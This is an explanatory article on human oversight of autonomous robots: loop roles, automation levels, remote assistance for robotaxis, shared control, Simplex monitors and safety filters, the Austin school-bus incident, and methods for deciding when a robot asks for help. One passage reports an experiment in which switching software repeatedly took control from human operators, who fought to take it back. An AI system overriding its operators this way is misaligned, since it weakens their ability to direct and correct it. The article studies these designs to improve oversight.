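# Human Oversight of Autonomous Robots: Dividing Decisions and Responsibility in Real Time

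## Roles, levels of automation and kinds of responsibility

Human oversight of autonomous robots is the work people do when they watch, advise or override machines that act on their own most of the time, such as robotaxis, warehouse arms, home robots and delivery robots. A robot's supervisor, the person who oversees it while it works, may stand beside it or sit at a screen thousands of miles away. Oversight jobs can differ widely, even for a single sidewalk delivery robot waiting to cross a road.

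A supervisor could drive the robot across the road with a joystick, which engineers call teleoperation. Or the robot's software could choose the moment, send the supervisor a picture of the road with a help request (a message asking for information, approval or control), and keep the robot at the curb until the supervisor approves. The robot could also go as soon as the software finds a gap in the traffic, while a supervisor watches live video, ready to press a stop button. Or the robot could cross with nobody watching, in which case an engineer made the human part of the decision months earlier by restricting the robot to crossings with signals and to walking pace.

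Each arrangement gives people a different decision right, meaning the authority to settle a given choice. One way to tell approving from watching is by what happens if the person does nothing. A robot that needs approval stays at the curb, while a robot that is only being watched crosses the street. A distracted approver therefore makes the customer wait a few more minutes, but a distracted watcher may allow much more serious harm.

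Human oversight requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene, according to the definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EDPS, the data protection authority for the European Union's own institutions. The paper accepts that oversight can also happen before deployment, as with the engineer's speed limit, but treats real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

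### In, on and out of the loop

Writing on these roles often describes them in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives the usual definitions. A human is in the loop when the system needs human input to continue, as the robot at the curb does while it waits for approval. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene but does not control it directly. A human is out of the loop when the system runs without real-time human input or oversight.

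Phrases such as "in the loop" are ambiguous unless the writer specifies which loop. One example is an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar and calculates its own intercept. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but not for the guidance, so whether there is a human in the loop depends on which function is meant.

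The same problem arises with the delivery robot. The supervisor decides whether it may enter the road, but the software must decide whether to brake for a cyclist who appears when the robot is halfway across, since the supervisor might see the cyclist too late. *Automated decision-making* (2022), a conceptual paper on the three arrangements, likewise ties the choice among them to the characteristics of the decision, and finds that keeping the human out of the loop suits quick decisions. A claim about the human's place in the loop must therefore specify the decision, and often the moment, because the supervisor's role can change during a single trip.

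Even when the decision is specified, the person may have only formal authority over it. According to the EDPS, operators may fail to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right, or because they feel less qualified than the machine. Sometimes people have no power to intervene at all. When the English exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardize grades in 2020, its external advisory group could not change how the algorithm was applied. Wagner's *Liable, but Not in Control?* uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a human rubber-stamps an otherwise automatic process, and includes self-driving cars as one of three cases. A system whose supervisor approves every crossing without looking fits that description, even though an organization chart would show a human in the loop.

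### Levels and stages of automation

The best-known attempt at a finer description came from underwater work. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control remote vehicles and manipulator arms at different degrees of automation, and included a ten-level scale. The table applies the later, tidier wording of that scale to the crossing.

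| Level | What the computer does at the curb |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help: the person judges the traffic, chooses the moment and steers |
| 2 | Lists all the options: cross now, wait, go round by another street |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then crosses |
| 7 | Crosses, then always informs the person |
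| 8 | Crosses, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Crosses, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person |

If the person doesn't respond, the robot stays at level 5 but goes at level 6. This is roughly the step from in the loop to on the loop. Levels 7 to 10 differ mainly in what the person is told afterwards.

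The scale also barely covers how the computer or the person learned about the traffic. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split a task into four stages (gathering information, analyzing it, deciding, and acting) and argued that designers can automate each to a different degree. In their view, the ten levels mostly describe the decision stage.

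In the version of the delivery robot that asks before it crosses, information gathering is highly automated, because cameras and other sensors collect all the information anyone will have about the road. Analysis is also highly automated, though slightly less so, because the software labels the vehicles and estimates the gap, but the supervisor can look at the same picture and disagree. The decision stage is at level 5. Action is highly automated, since the robot controls its own wheels and brakes after approval. If the supervisor took the joystick, the ratings for decision and action would drop to the lowest level, while the rating for information gathering would stay the same.

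A single overall number would hide the weak point in this design, which is that the supervisor decides using a picture from the robot's sensors and labels added by its software. If a parked van hides an oncoming car from the camera, the supervisor does not see the car either. The EDPS makes a related point about recommendation systems, whose outputs frame a person's choices before the person has made one.

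Road vehicles have a separate scale, which is easy to confuse with this one. *J3016* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, rates how much of the driving a system performs, from Level 0 to Level 5. At Levels 1 and 2, a human driver does part of the work and supervises the rest. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system can also bring the vehicle to a safe stop without human help, and at Level 5 it can do all this without being restricted to set conditions. Level 5 on the 1978 scale means that the system needs a human's approval, whereas SAE Level 5 means full automation. A Level 4 robotaxi can still request approval for one unusual maneuver, because the SAE level describes the design of the driving system (the hardware and software that drives the vehicle),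 while the 1978 level describes a single decision.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

For people who work at a distance, the most important distinction in SAE International's standard is between remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage, and the driving system continues to do all the driving. In one of the standard's examples, a vehicle has stopped for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In remote driving, a person performs some or all of the driving in real time, including braking, steering or acceleration, and has authority to overrule the driving system on the vehicle's motion. The standard covers road vehicles, but the distinction also applies fairly well to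 sidewalk robots.

The role of a supervisor who continuously watches a robot and can stop it is harder to classify. SAE defines remote assistance as a response to an event, which continuous watching is not. In its vocabulary, the British standards body BSI (2023) classifies any monitoring from beyond line of sight "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention" as remote driving, and it excludes such interventions from remote assistance. Under these definitions, a supervisor who watches from beyond line of sight, ready to press a stop button, is a remote driver even if they never press it.

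Both kinds of remote work depend on the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may pull onto the shoulder, return to a depot or stop in its lane. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium's best-practice document, states that the driving system should reach this condition when circumstances exceed its abilities, with remote assistance as a possible complement. Several companies also rely on it when the connection fails. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report on the industry's remote staff, objects that this plan assumes the vehicle can reach the condition without guidance.

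How low a "minimal" risk is also depends on where the robot stops. The delivery robot at the curb is about as safe as it will ever be, but if it stops halfway across the road it is an obstruction, even though it is stable and stationary. In SAE's example of what can happen next, a delivery vehicle breaks down on a campus road and parks at the side, and a remote driver brings it back to its yard.

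Companies differ in how far a remote person may go in moving a stopped vehicle. Markey, a US senator, asked seven of them about this in February 2026. Aurora does not allow remote driving of its driverless trucks; Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that remote staff only inform and advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so. May Mobility's agents suggest maneuvers or approve ones that the vehicle proposes outside its pre-approved behavior. The driving system can still reject, adjust or delay what they send, so an agent's approval permits a maneuver but does not require it.

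Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes its agents' role as assistance. They answer specific requests and do not continuously monitor any vehicle, and the driving system can use or reject what they send. The exception is the company's US-based Event Response Team, the only team that could move a stopped car, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In its letter to Markey, Waymo said a trained member of that team could prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo calls this a prompt, but it is close to SAE's line between remote assistance and remote driving because a person would choose when the car moves. The letter does not specify who would watch for obstacles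 meanwhile.

Tesla allows remote operators to drive its cars directly as a last resort, according to its letter of March 26, 2026. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The driving system must first grant access, so the software decides whether the human may drive. Tesla says this is meant to move a car quickly out of a bad spot without waiting for a first responder or field worker.

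These answers also use the loop terms, though not always consistently. Zoox's letter puts its remote staff outside the loop until a car requests help, but it also says they monitor the fleet, which counts as being on the loop under most definitions.

The roles are not tied to job titles either. A police officer, for example, can briefly become the driver in SAE's sense. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described an officer who found an unresponsive Waymo car in the middle of an emergency. He scanned a code on its side to reach the company's specialists and got into the front seat about 30 seconds later. With Waymo on the line, he needed nearly another minute to disengage the driving system and drive the car into a parking garage.

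### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "loop", has more than one meaning. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman as saying that under the consortium's document "the vehicle itself retains full responsibility for safe operation". Responsibility here means a task assigned before anything goes wrong, since avoiding collisions is the vehicle's job and not the remote assistant's. (Koopman worries about a car that fails to call for help when it should, "driving confused without realizing it".) Responsibility for an outcome arises afterwards, when somebody has to answer for what happened. A vehicle cannot take on this second kind because it cannot apologize or pay damages.

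How well a person does the task can also differ from how the crossing turns out. A supervisor who looks away during the crossing has failed at the task even if the robot arrives undamaged. If a wheel snaps off in the road while the supervisor is watching carefully, the supervisor has still done the task, but the accident needs another explanation.

Responsibility for an outcome has three senses that need separate names. Causal responsibility is how far a person's or machine's contribution determined what happened, so even a snapped wheel can be causally responsible. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, which on most accounts requires some control over the event and some chance of foreseeing it. Legal liability means being required by law to pay or answer for the outcome, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy.

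Different parties can bear these kinds of responsibility. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites the finding to dispute the industry's assurance that driving systems ignore dangerous advice. The assistant and the driving system share causal responsibility, since the assistant supplied the wrong information and the driving system acted on it. According to Waymo, refusing unsafe suggestions was the driving system's task.

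Blame is harder to assign. If the assistant was careless, the assistant is partly to blame. If the video was stale or unclear, the assistant may have answered reasonably based on what it showed, and more of the blame falls on the people who designed or ran the connection. Markey's office raised the possibility of outdated information without establishing it. Liability could differ from blame, because a law that treats the company behind the driving system as the driver would penalize Waymo even if the assistant alone had been careless. Conversely, in the quasi-automated systems that Wagner describes, the person at the screen may be liable for a decision that the machine had, in practice, already made.

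## Combining human and robot commands, and deciding which prevails

A supervisor and a robot's software can both send commands to the same wheels, but the robot can carry out only one command at a time. Its designers therefore have to decide how to combine the two commands and whose command prevails when they conflict. The party that prevails need not be the one that normally steers.

### Taking turns, blending and switching

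Control is shared when the human and the computer are active at the same time, and traded when they take turns. Sheridan and Verplank drew this basic distinction in their 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) start from it in their review of 42 papers, *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*.

Tesla's last-resort remote driving is a case of traded control. According to Tesla's letter to Markey, before the car accepts direct input, it should be stationary (elsewhere the letter allows up to 2 mph), and the system verifies the connection quality and the vehicle's health. The remote operator then drives. With traded control, it is usually clear who was in command at a given moment, which helps anyone investigating what went wrong. The handover is the risky part, because the new driver takes over in a situation they didn't create.

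Blended control is the most common form of shared control. The robot executes a weighted sum of the two commands:

u = (1 − a)·u_human + a·u_robot

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and a is the robot's share of it, between 0 and 1. At a = 0 the supervisor has plain joystick control, and at a = 1 the robot drives itself. If the supervisor of a delivery robot commands 1 m/s, the software commands 0.4 m/s, and a is 0.25, the robot moves at 0.85 m/s.

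The share *a* can vary. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) quotes an influential version by Dragan and Srinivasa in which *a* depends on the situation and the robot's part of the sum comes from a prediction of what the user intends. A robot arm might raise *a* as it becomes clearer which of two cups the user is reaching for. If the prediction is wrong, the user has to work against the arm to reach the other cup.

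Averaging also causes trouble when both commands are sensible. Suppose the supervisor steers 20 degrees left to get round a bollard while the software steers 20 degrees right. Either command alone would miss the bollard, but with a = 0.5 the robot drives straight into it. A stop button has to bypass the blend, because if the supervisor commands zero speed and the software commands 1 m/s, an even blend keeps the robot moving at 0.5 m/s.

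Variable autonomy is the broader idea that a robot's level of independence can change during a task as circumstances change. Reinmund and colleagues give the example of a disaster robot that a person drives while the radio link is good, and that navigates for itself when the link fades. They count traded control as a simple form of variable autonomy with only two settings. Their review finds that research on variable autonomy, under many names including adjustable, sliding and dynamic autonomy, repeatedly addresses who starts a change of level, why, and when. In some systems only the human can start a change, while in mixed-initiative systems the software can too.

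### An experiment on who should switch

Letting the software take control might help when the operator is overloaded or distracted. Chiou and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot, using software that could switch between joystick and autonomous driving when the robot was doing badly.

The software needed a measure of "badly". A route planner with an idealized, obstacle-free view of the surroundings continually calculated how fast the robot should be moving toward its goal. The software compared this with the robot's actual speed and smoothed the shortfall with a running average:

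E_t = α·e_t + (1 − α)·E_(t−1)

In this formula, e_t is the latest shortfall, E_t is the running average, and α is the weight of the newest reading, which the team set at 0.06. Only a long hesitation changes the average much. The team set the threshold for a large error at 0.07 m/s after replaying earlier trials to find the settings that best matched when human operators had chosen to switch. The shortfall could not exceed 0.1 m/s, so a robot that stopped completely would cross the threshold after about 20 readings. Once the average crossed the threshold, the software switched modes unless the robot was reversing, which the team took as a sign that the party in control was already correcting the problem.

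In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot through an arena of 11 by 13.5 m and back. In one area, artificial noise in the laser scanner hampered the autonomous mode. In another, the operators had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object, which distracted them from driving. In the second experiment, 12 volunteers in another room drove a real robot through a corridor and two offices in a mock search for disaster victims. A stuffed meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. After leaving each search area, the operator had to mark the victim, a hazard sign and the robot's route on a paper floor plan.

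| Who could switch modes | Simulated robot: mean time | Simulated robot: workload | Real robot: mean time | Real robot: workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (joystick only) | not tested | not tested | 366.3 s | 38.9 |
| Human only | 418.5 s | 43.6 | 327.9 s | 25.9 |
| Software only | 392.3 s | 28.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Either | 374.2 s | 33.2 | 349.5 s | 29.9 |

Workload is the operators' own rating on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means a harder task.

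In simulation, runs were fastest when either the human or the robot could switch, about 11% faster than when only the human could. The team acknowledges that practice may account for some of the gain, because the same people had done the human-only runs in the same arena seven months earlier.

The second experiment removed that problem by rotating the order of the modes, and the advantage disappeared. Operators were reliably faster when they alone could switch than when they had only a joystick. When the software could switch as well, the average time fell between those two and did not differ reliably from either.

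Chiou and colleagues describe a conflict for control between operators and the robot's software. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, and others struggled to get through a doorway that a box had narrowed. The software detected only the robot's poor progress toward its goal, so it switched to autonomous driving, and the operators switched back. The software could not intervene for a couple of seconds after each switch, but this pause did not prevent the conflict.

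The counts fit that explanation. Runs averaged 9.1 switches when only the operator could make them and 15.1 when the software could too. Of those 15.1, the software made 3.4 and the operators made 11.7, which is 2.6 more than they made on their own. Operators would make roughly that many extra switches if they undid most of the software's, although averages from 12 people can't establish that they did. Runs with more switches by the software also took longer, but the software may have switched more often for operators who were already slow.

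I would not read these results as a case against letting software take over.

The software worked well in simulation, where slow progress nearly always meant trouble. It was less effective in the building because operators could have good reasons to go slowly, which it could not detect.

### Mode confusion

Mode confusion is a person's mistaken belief about which mode a machine is in, and so about what it will do next. If a supervisor lets go of the joystick, the robot stops in joystick mode but keeps driving in autonomous mode. It is worse when the software hands control to a supervisor who is looking elsewhere and assumes the robot is still driving itself, because then nobody is controlling the robot.

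The operators who fought the software in the second experiment, by contrast, seem to have known which mode the robot was in but disagreed with the choice. Whenever the software switched modes, Chiou and colleagues' system played the alarm that signals engine failure in aircraft, then named the new mode in a synthetic voice. It also showed a message on the screen.

Such alerts show the operator that the mode has changed but not why, and the team suggests that a more transparent system might reduce the conflicts. Alerts can also arrive late. In one of the offices, weak Wi-Fi delayed both the operator's commands and the screen updates, and a late update can show a mode that the robot has already left. Changes in blended control are even harder to announce, because the robot's share of control may change many times a second with no single moment of handover. The operator may notice only that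 the joystick has become less effective.

Knowing the mode matters less if the operator trusts the software to work acceptably in any mode. One participant in the simulation said that "even if I completely neglect the robot", it would at least do something meaningful. That was a fair description, because the software would eventually switch an idle robot to autonomous driving. The same trust would be dangerous with a robot that hands over control and then waits for the human.

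### Who has the last word

Under any of these arrangements, a dangerous command can still reach the motors, whether it comes from the supervisor, the software or a blend of the two. Designers often add a separate layer that can override such commands.

One such design is Simplex, which engineers developed in the 1990s to run complex control software without having to trust it. It adds a simple controller whose behavior engineers have verified, and a monitor that chooses between the two controllers. At each check, the monitor determines whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe if the complex one ran until the next check. If it could, the complex controller continues; otherwise, the simple one takes over.

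For example, suppose a robot is 3 m from a person, heading toward them at 3 m/s, and must stay at least 1 m away. Its simple controller only brakes, at 3 m/s², and the monitor checks ten times a second. Braking from 3 m/s takes 1.5 m, and the robot would cover another 0.3 m before the next check, so the monitor lets it continue only if it has at least 1.8 m left before the 1 m limit. It has 2 m, so it continues at full speed. A tenth of a second later it has 1.7 m, so the monitor switches to braking, and the robot stops 1.2 m from the person.

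The untrusted controller can also be a human with a joystick. The monitor uses distances and speeds, so it would brake the same way whether a person or software commanded 3 m/s.

Simplex is only as safe as its fallback, and braking is a poor fallback for a delivery robot halfway across a road. Designers also need a rule for when to return control to the complex controller. If the monitor returns it as soon as the robot has a little room, the complex controller may speed up again and force another switch, much as the operators and the software did in the corridor.

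A safety filter intervenes more gently. At each moment it computes which commands are permitted and picks the one closest to what the supervisor or software requested. If the requested command is permitted, the filter passes it through unchanged.

For the same robot and person, suppose the rule is that the robot's speed toward the person may not exceed 1 per second times the spare distance:

u ≤ k·(d − d_min)

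The distance d is 3 m, the minimum d_min is 1 m, and k is 1 per second, so the limit is 2 m/s. If the supervisor requests 3 m/s, the robot moves at 2 m/s, the nearest permitted speed. A request for 1.5 m/s would pass unchanged.

The speed limit falls as the robot approaches the person, to 1 m/s at 2 m and 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m. If the supervisor keeps asking for 3 m/s, the distance after t seconds is 1 + 2e^(−t) meters. The robot is about 1.1 m away after three seconds and continues to approach, but in theory it never comes closer than 1 m.

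That calculation assumes the person stands still. If the person walks toward the robot at 1 m/s, the rule has to apply to how fast the gap closes. The filter would then allow the robot only 1 m/s at a distance of 3 m, stop it at 2 m, and make it back away at any shorter distance.

With this kind of filter, the supervisor can always slow the robot down but can't exceed the maximum speed the filter sets. The filter intervenes earlier than Simplex but takes away less of the supervisor's control.

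Both designs also depend on the robot's measurements. If its sensors put the person at 3 m when the true distance is 2.5 m, the filter allows 2 m/s when the limit should be 1.5 m/s. A person the sensors miss does not slow the robot at all.

### The promise to refuse bad advice

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reported that all seven robotaxi companies it questioned assured it that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. In Motional's procedure, the car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which the remote agent can approve or replace. The driving system then checks its surroundings again when it executes the plan and won't proceed if, for example, an object is in the planned path.

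Waymo's letter to Markey describes a comparable case in which a car delayed taking a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Waymo wrote that its system is designed to refuse unsafe "path suggestions" and that it tests this in every software release. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands, which protects against old instructions but not false ones.

Zoox made the broadest promise. It wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality" or presents a safety risk, even if the remote worker's video was out of date. Taken literally, this covers a wrong answer to a factual question, but Zoox did not explain how the car would recognize one.

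### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, describes how a Waymo car, acting on a remote agent's wrong answer, passed a school bus. At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right lane to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane for eastbound traffic, no divider and a 35 mph speed limit. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

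An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, in the left eastbound through lane. It was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus, as Texas law requires when a bus displays its stop signals. Three passenger cars then drove past in the westbound lane next to the bus.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car set off and passed the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it did the same. In all, six vehicles passed the stopped bus, and there was no crash.

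The account does not explain why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see. Markey's office raised a slow connection as a possibility, but that would probably not explain much, because the bus was standing still with its arms out and Waymo puts the median one-way delay to its US centers at about 150 milliseconds. A frozen or unclear picture, or a simple mistake, would be a better explanation.

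Waymo sent its letter about refusing unsafe suggestions on February 17, five weeks after the event. Markey had asked for details of every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, but Waymo declined to provide them in the letter, calling them confidential business information. The NTSB published its account two weeks later.

The investigation is still open. The NTSB is also looking at a January 14 incident in Austin involving a bus on a special-needs route, and later added one from March 25, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The federal road safety regulator is examining whether Waymo's earlier software fix for school buses worked, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo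 Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November.

### Why a filter can miss a false answer

Waymo has not published how its software used the agent's answer, but a simple model shows how a car could block unsafe paths and still pass the bus. Suppose the software sets the car's maximum speed to zero while a school bus ahead has active signals. As long as the software classifies the signals as active, a safety filter will turn every request to move into a stop. If the agent's "No" changes that setting to inactive, the limit disappears, and the filter then checks the road for obstacles. The bus was on the other side of the street, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that anything was blocking the Waymo car's lane, so the filter would not stop the car.

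The danger was that a child might run into the road. A filter that measures distances to objects can't respond to a child it hasn't detected. Drivers might not see the child in time either, so the law makes them wait for the bus's signals instead of relying on their view of the road.

A self-driving car can check a remote agent's directions about movement more easily than an answer about a bus's signals, because it can compare the directions with the free space around it. For example, after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, a remote agent gave it directions to move to the curb, according to a separate NTSB account. To check an answer about a bus's signals, the car needs its own evidence about the signals.

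The car in Austin probably had some evidence of its own, since it had stopped for the bus before anyone advised it to, and its question mentioned both a school bus and active signals. Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their help requests on their own before an agent replies, so the software evidently keeps working on the problem while it waits. The software could keep its own estimate and compare it with the agent's answer.

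Some invented numbers show what the comparison could add. Say the car's cameras indicate a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time, whichever answer is right. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

A car that simply accepts the "No" treats this 32% chance as zero. If the car instead made the comparison, it would stay where it is and ask a second agent. If the second agent also says "No", the chance falls to about 2%, provided the two agents make their mistakes independently. They may not, since a blurred picture could mislead both.

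The check fails when the camera data is wrong in the same way as the agent's answer. It can also be too strict, since a car that rejected every answer that conflicted with its camera data could never get past the empty bag in SAE's example.

One way around this is to treat the two answers differently. The car can accept a "Yes" immediately, because waiting behind the stop arms does little harm if the answer is wrong. A "No" lets the car go, so the software could require more before acting on it, such as a second agent's agreement or a clear view of the lights going off. This would leave some cars waiting a long time beside a parked bus with a jammed stop arm.

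## How a robot decides to ask for help

A help request has a cost even when the answer is right. The supervisor has to break off other work, and the robot has to wait. In return, the supervisor may prevent a mistake, although supervisors also make mistakes, like the agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin. A simple rule weighs these against each other. The robot should ask when

(p_robot − p_human) × L > c

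Here p_robot is the probability of a wrong choice if the robot acts alone, p_human is the probability of a wrong choice if the supervisor decides, L is the loss from a wrong choice, and c is the loss from asking.

Suppose a delivery robot has a 5% chance of misjudging a crossing and a supervisor has a 2% chance. A misjudgment costs $1,000, and asking the supervisor costs $10. Asking reduces the chance of a misjudgment from 5% to 2%, which lowers the expected loss by 0.03 × $1,000 = $30. This is more than the $10 cost of asking, so the robot should ask.

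Small changes can reverse this result. If the robot is halfway across the road and waiting adds 25 to the cost, asking costs 35 and saves only 30. If the robot is safe at the curb but the video is so poor that the supervisor is wrong 4.5% of the time, asking still costs 10 but saves only 5. At the curb, asking stops being worthwhile once the supervisor's error rate reaches 4%. Asking also costs more when other robots are already waiting for the same supervisor.

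### Where the robot's error rate comes from

The rule is easy to compute once the robot's designers have the four numbers, but p_robot is hard to get. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) tested whether current AI models can supply it. They simulated a robot arm that had just failed at a task, for example by dropping an object. The arm had one prepared repair for each possible cause, such as squeezing harder after a weak grip, so it had to identify the cause to choose the right repair.

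They measured costs in retries. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong repair costs 11 (including the correct one that has to follow), and a question costs 3. The helper was a script standing in for a person. It named the true cause 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

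acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p

asking: 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p

The 0.15 term accounts for the robot falling back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful reply. Asking and acting have equal expected costs when p is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 for asking and 7.0 for acting. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act. If the cost of a question rose from 3 to 6, the robot should ask only when p is below 0.24. At 10, it should never ask.

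However, the six vision-language models in the study (models that take in images and text) barely changed how often they asked for help, even when the cost of a question rose fourfold. Their stated confidence gave no indication of whether their diagnoses were right. The layout of the prompt mattered more. When Pathak and Krishna moved the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the start, refusals fell from 78–100% to 0–6% in half of the cases they checked. They recommend basing requests for help on a model's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence.

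Some of these questions didn't need a person. Classifiers using the arm's force sensors identified why an object was dropped 99% of the time, while the best classifier using camera images managed about 55%. A remote supervisor who saw only the camera images might not do much better than that classifier. The scripted helper avoided this problem because it had access to the true cause.

### Conformal prediction

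Measured accuracy gives one number for a whole class of situations, but a robot also has to tell the easy cases from the hard ones. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, helps by turning a model's raw confidence into a shortlist of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that plan with language models, in a system called KnowNo.

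In one KnowNo example, a person tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. A language model writes several possible next steps, and KnowNo adds "an option not listed here". The model then picks from these as in a multiple-choice test, and the probability it gives each option serves as its confidence in that option.

The engineers calibrate the system beforehand on past cases in which a person has marked the right option. Each case gets a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, so a high score means that the model gave the right answer little weight. They sort the scores and choose one as the threshold. With N cases and an error target of ε, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

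k = (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 cases and a 10% error target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

If that score is 0.70, KnowNo keeps every option in a new case that has a confidence of at least 0.30. Suppose the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both stay on the shortlist, and the robot asks which one the person means. With scores of 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl remains, and the robot goes ahead. The robot also asks for help when no option reaches 0.30.

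If the new case arose in the same way as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all the scores are ranked together. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Whenever it is, the right option passes the threshold, so the right option is on the shortlist at least 90% of the time.

This argument doesn't require the model's confidence to be accurate. A worse model gets a looser threshold, which leads to longer shortlists and more questions. Ren and colleagues tested the system with GPT-3.5, which was biased toward the last two options in the list. The system still met its 85% target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2.

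KnowNo needs an adjustment for tasks with several steps, since each action affects what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues treat the whole task as one case and score it by the step at which the model had the least confidence in the right option. They tested this on a real arm sorting toy food according to a person's preferences, with a success target of 75%. Over 50 trials, the arm succeeded 74% of the time. It asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, tuned to plan equally well, asked at 72% of steps. Without help, the arm succeeded 38% of the time.

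### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all cases, including those in which the robot asks for help, so the robot can be right less than 90% of the time when it acts alone. Suppose a robot faces 100 cases, asks in 60 and acts alone in 40. If the shortlist omits the right option in 10 cases, and the robot acts alone in all 10, it is wrong in a quarter of its unsupervised actions but still meets the target.

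The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too strict. To reduce this risk, Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration cases and adjusted the threshold so that the target would hold with 99% probability for the set they had.

KnowNo's guarantee of task success also assumes that the person answers correctly, the text description covers the relevant objects, and the robot can carry out the step it chooses. The last assumption failed fairly often when a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The robot had an acceptable plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%.

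The most fragile assumption is that new cases resemble the calibration cases. Statisticians call the required property exchangeability. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines it as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases change order. If a robot is calibrated in daylight and sent out at night, the new cases may not satisfy this condition. A software update can also break it, since a new control policy can lead the robot into different situations. This matters in practice because, according to *SAFECAST* (2026), engineers generally calibrate failure detectors for robots under the original conditions, while the robots' control policies remain sensitive to changes after deployment.

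The error target also doesn't depend on how bad an error would be. A 10% error rate is fine for a robot choosing between two sodas, but when an error means a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100 per case, twice that of the delivery robot acting alone. A designer who wants the policy with the lowest expected loss still needs to compare expected losses.

### Asking during a movement

KnowNo chooses among a few written options, but many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Its errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot. *INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) looks for warning signs in the model's output. The model generates each short stretch of movement as a series of tokens, which are codes that software converts into motion, and assigns a probability to every token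 it could choose. INSIGHT computes four measures of uncertainty for each token, including how widely the probabilities are spread. A small neural network then uses these measures from the whole series to determine whether the robot should ask for help.

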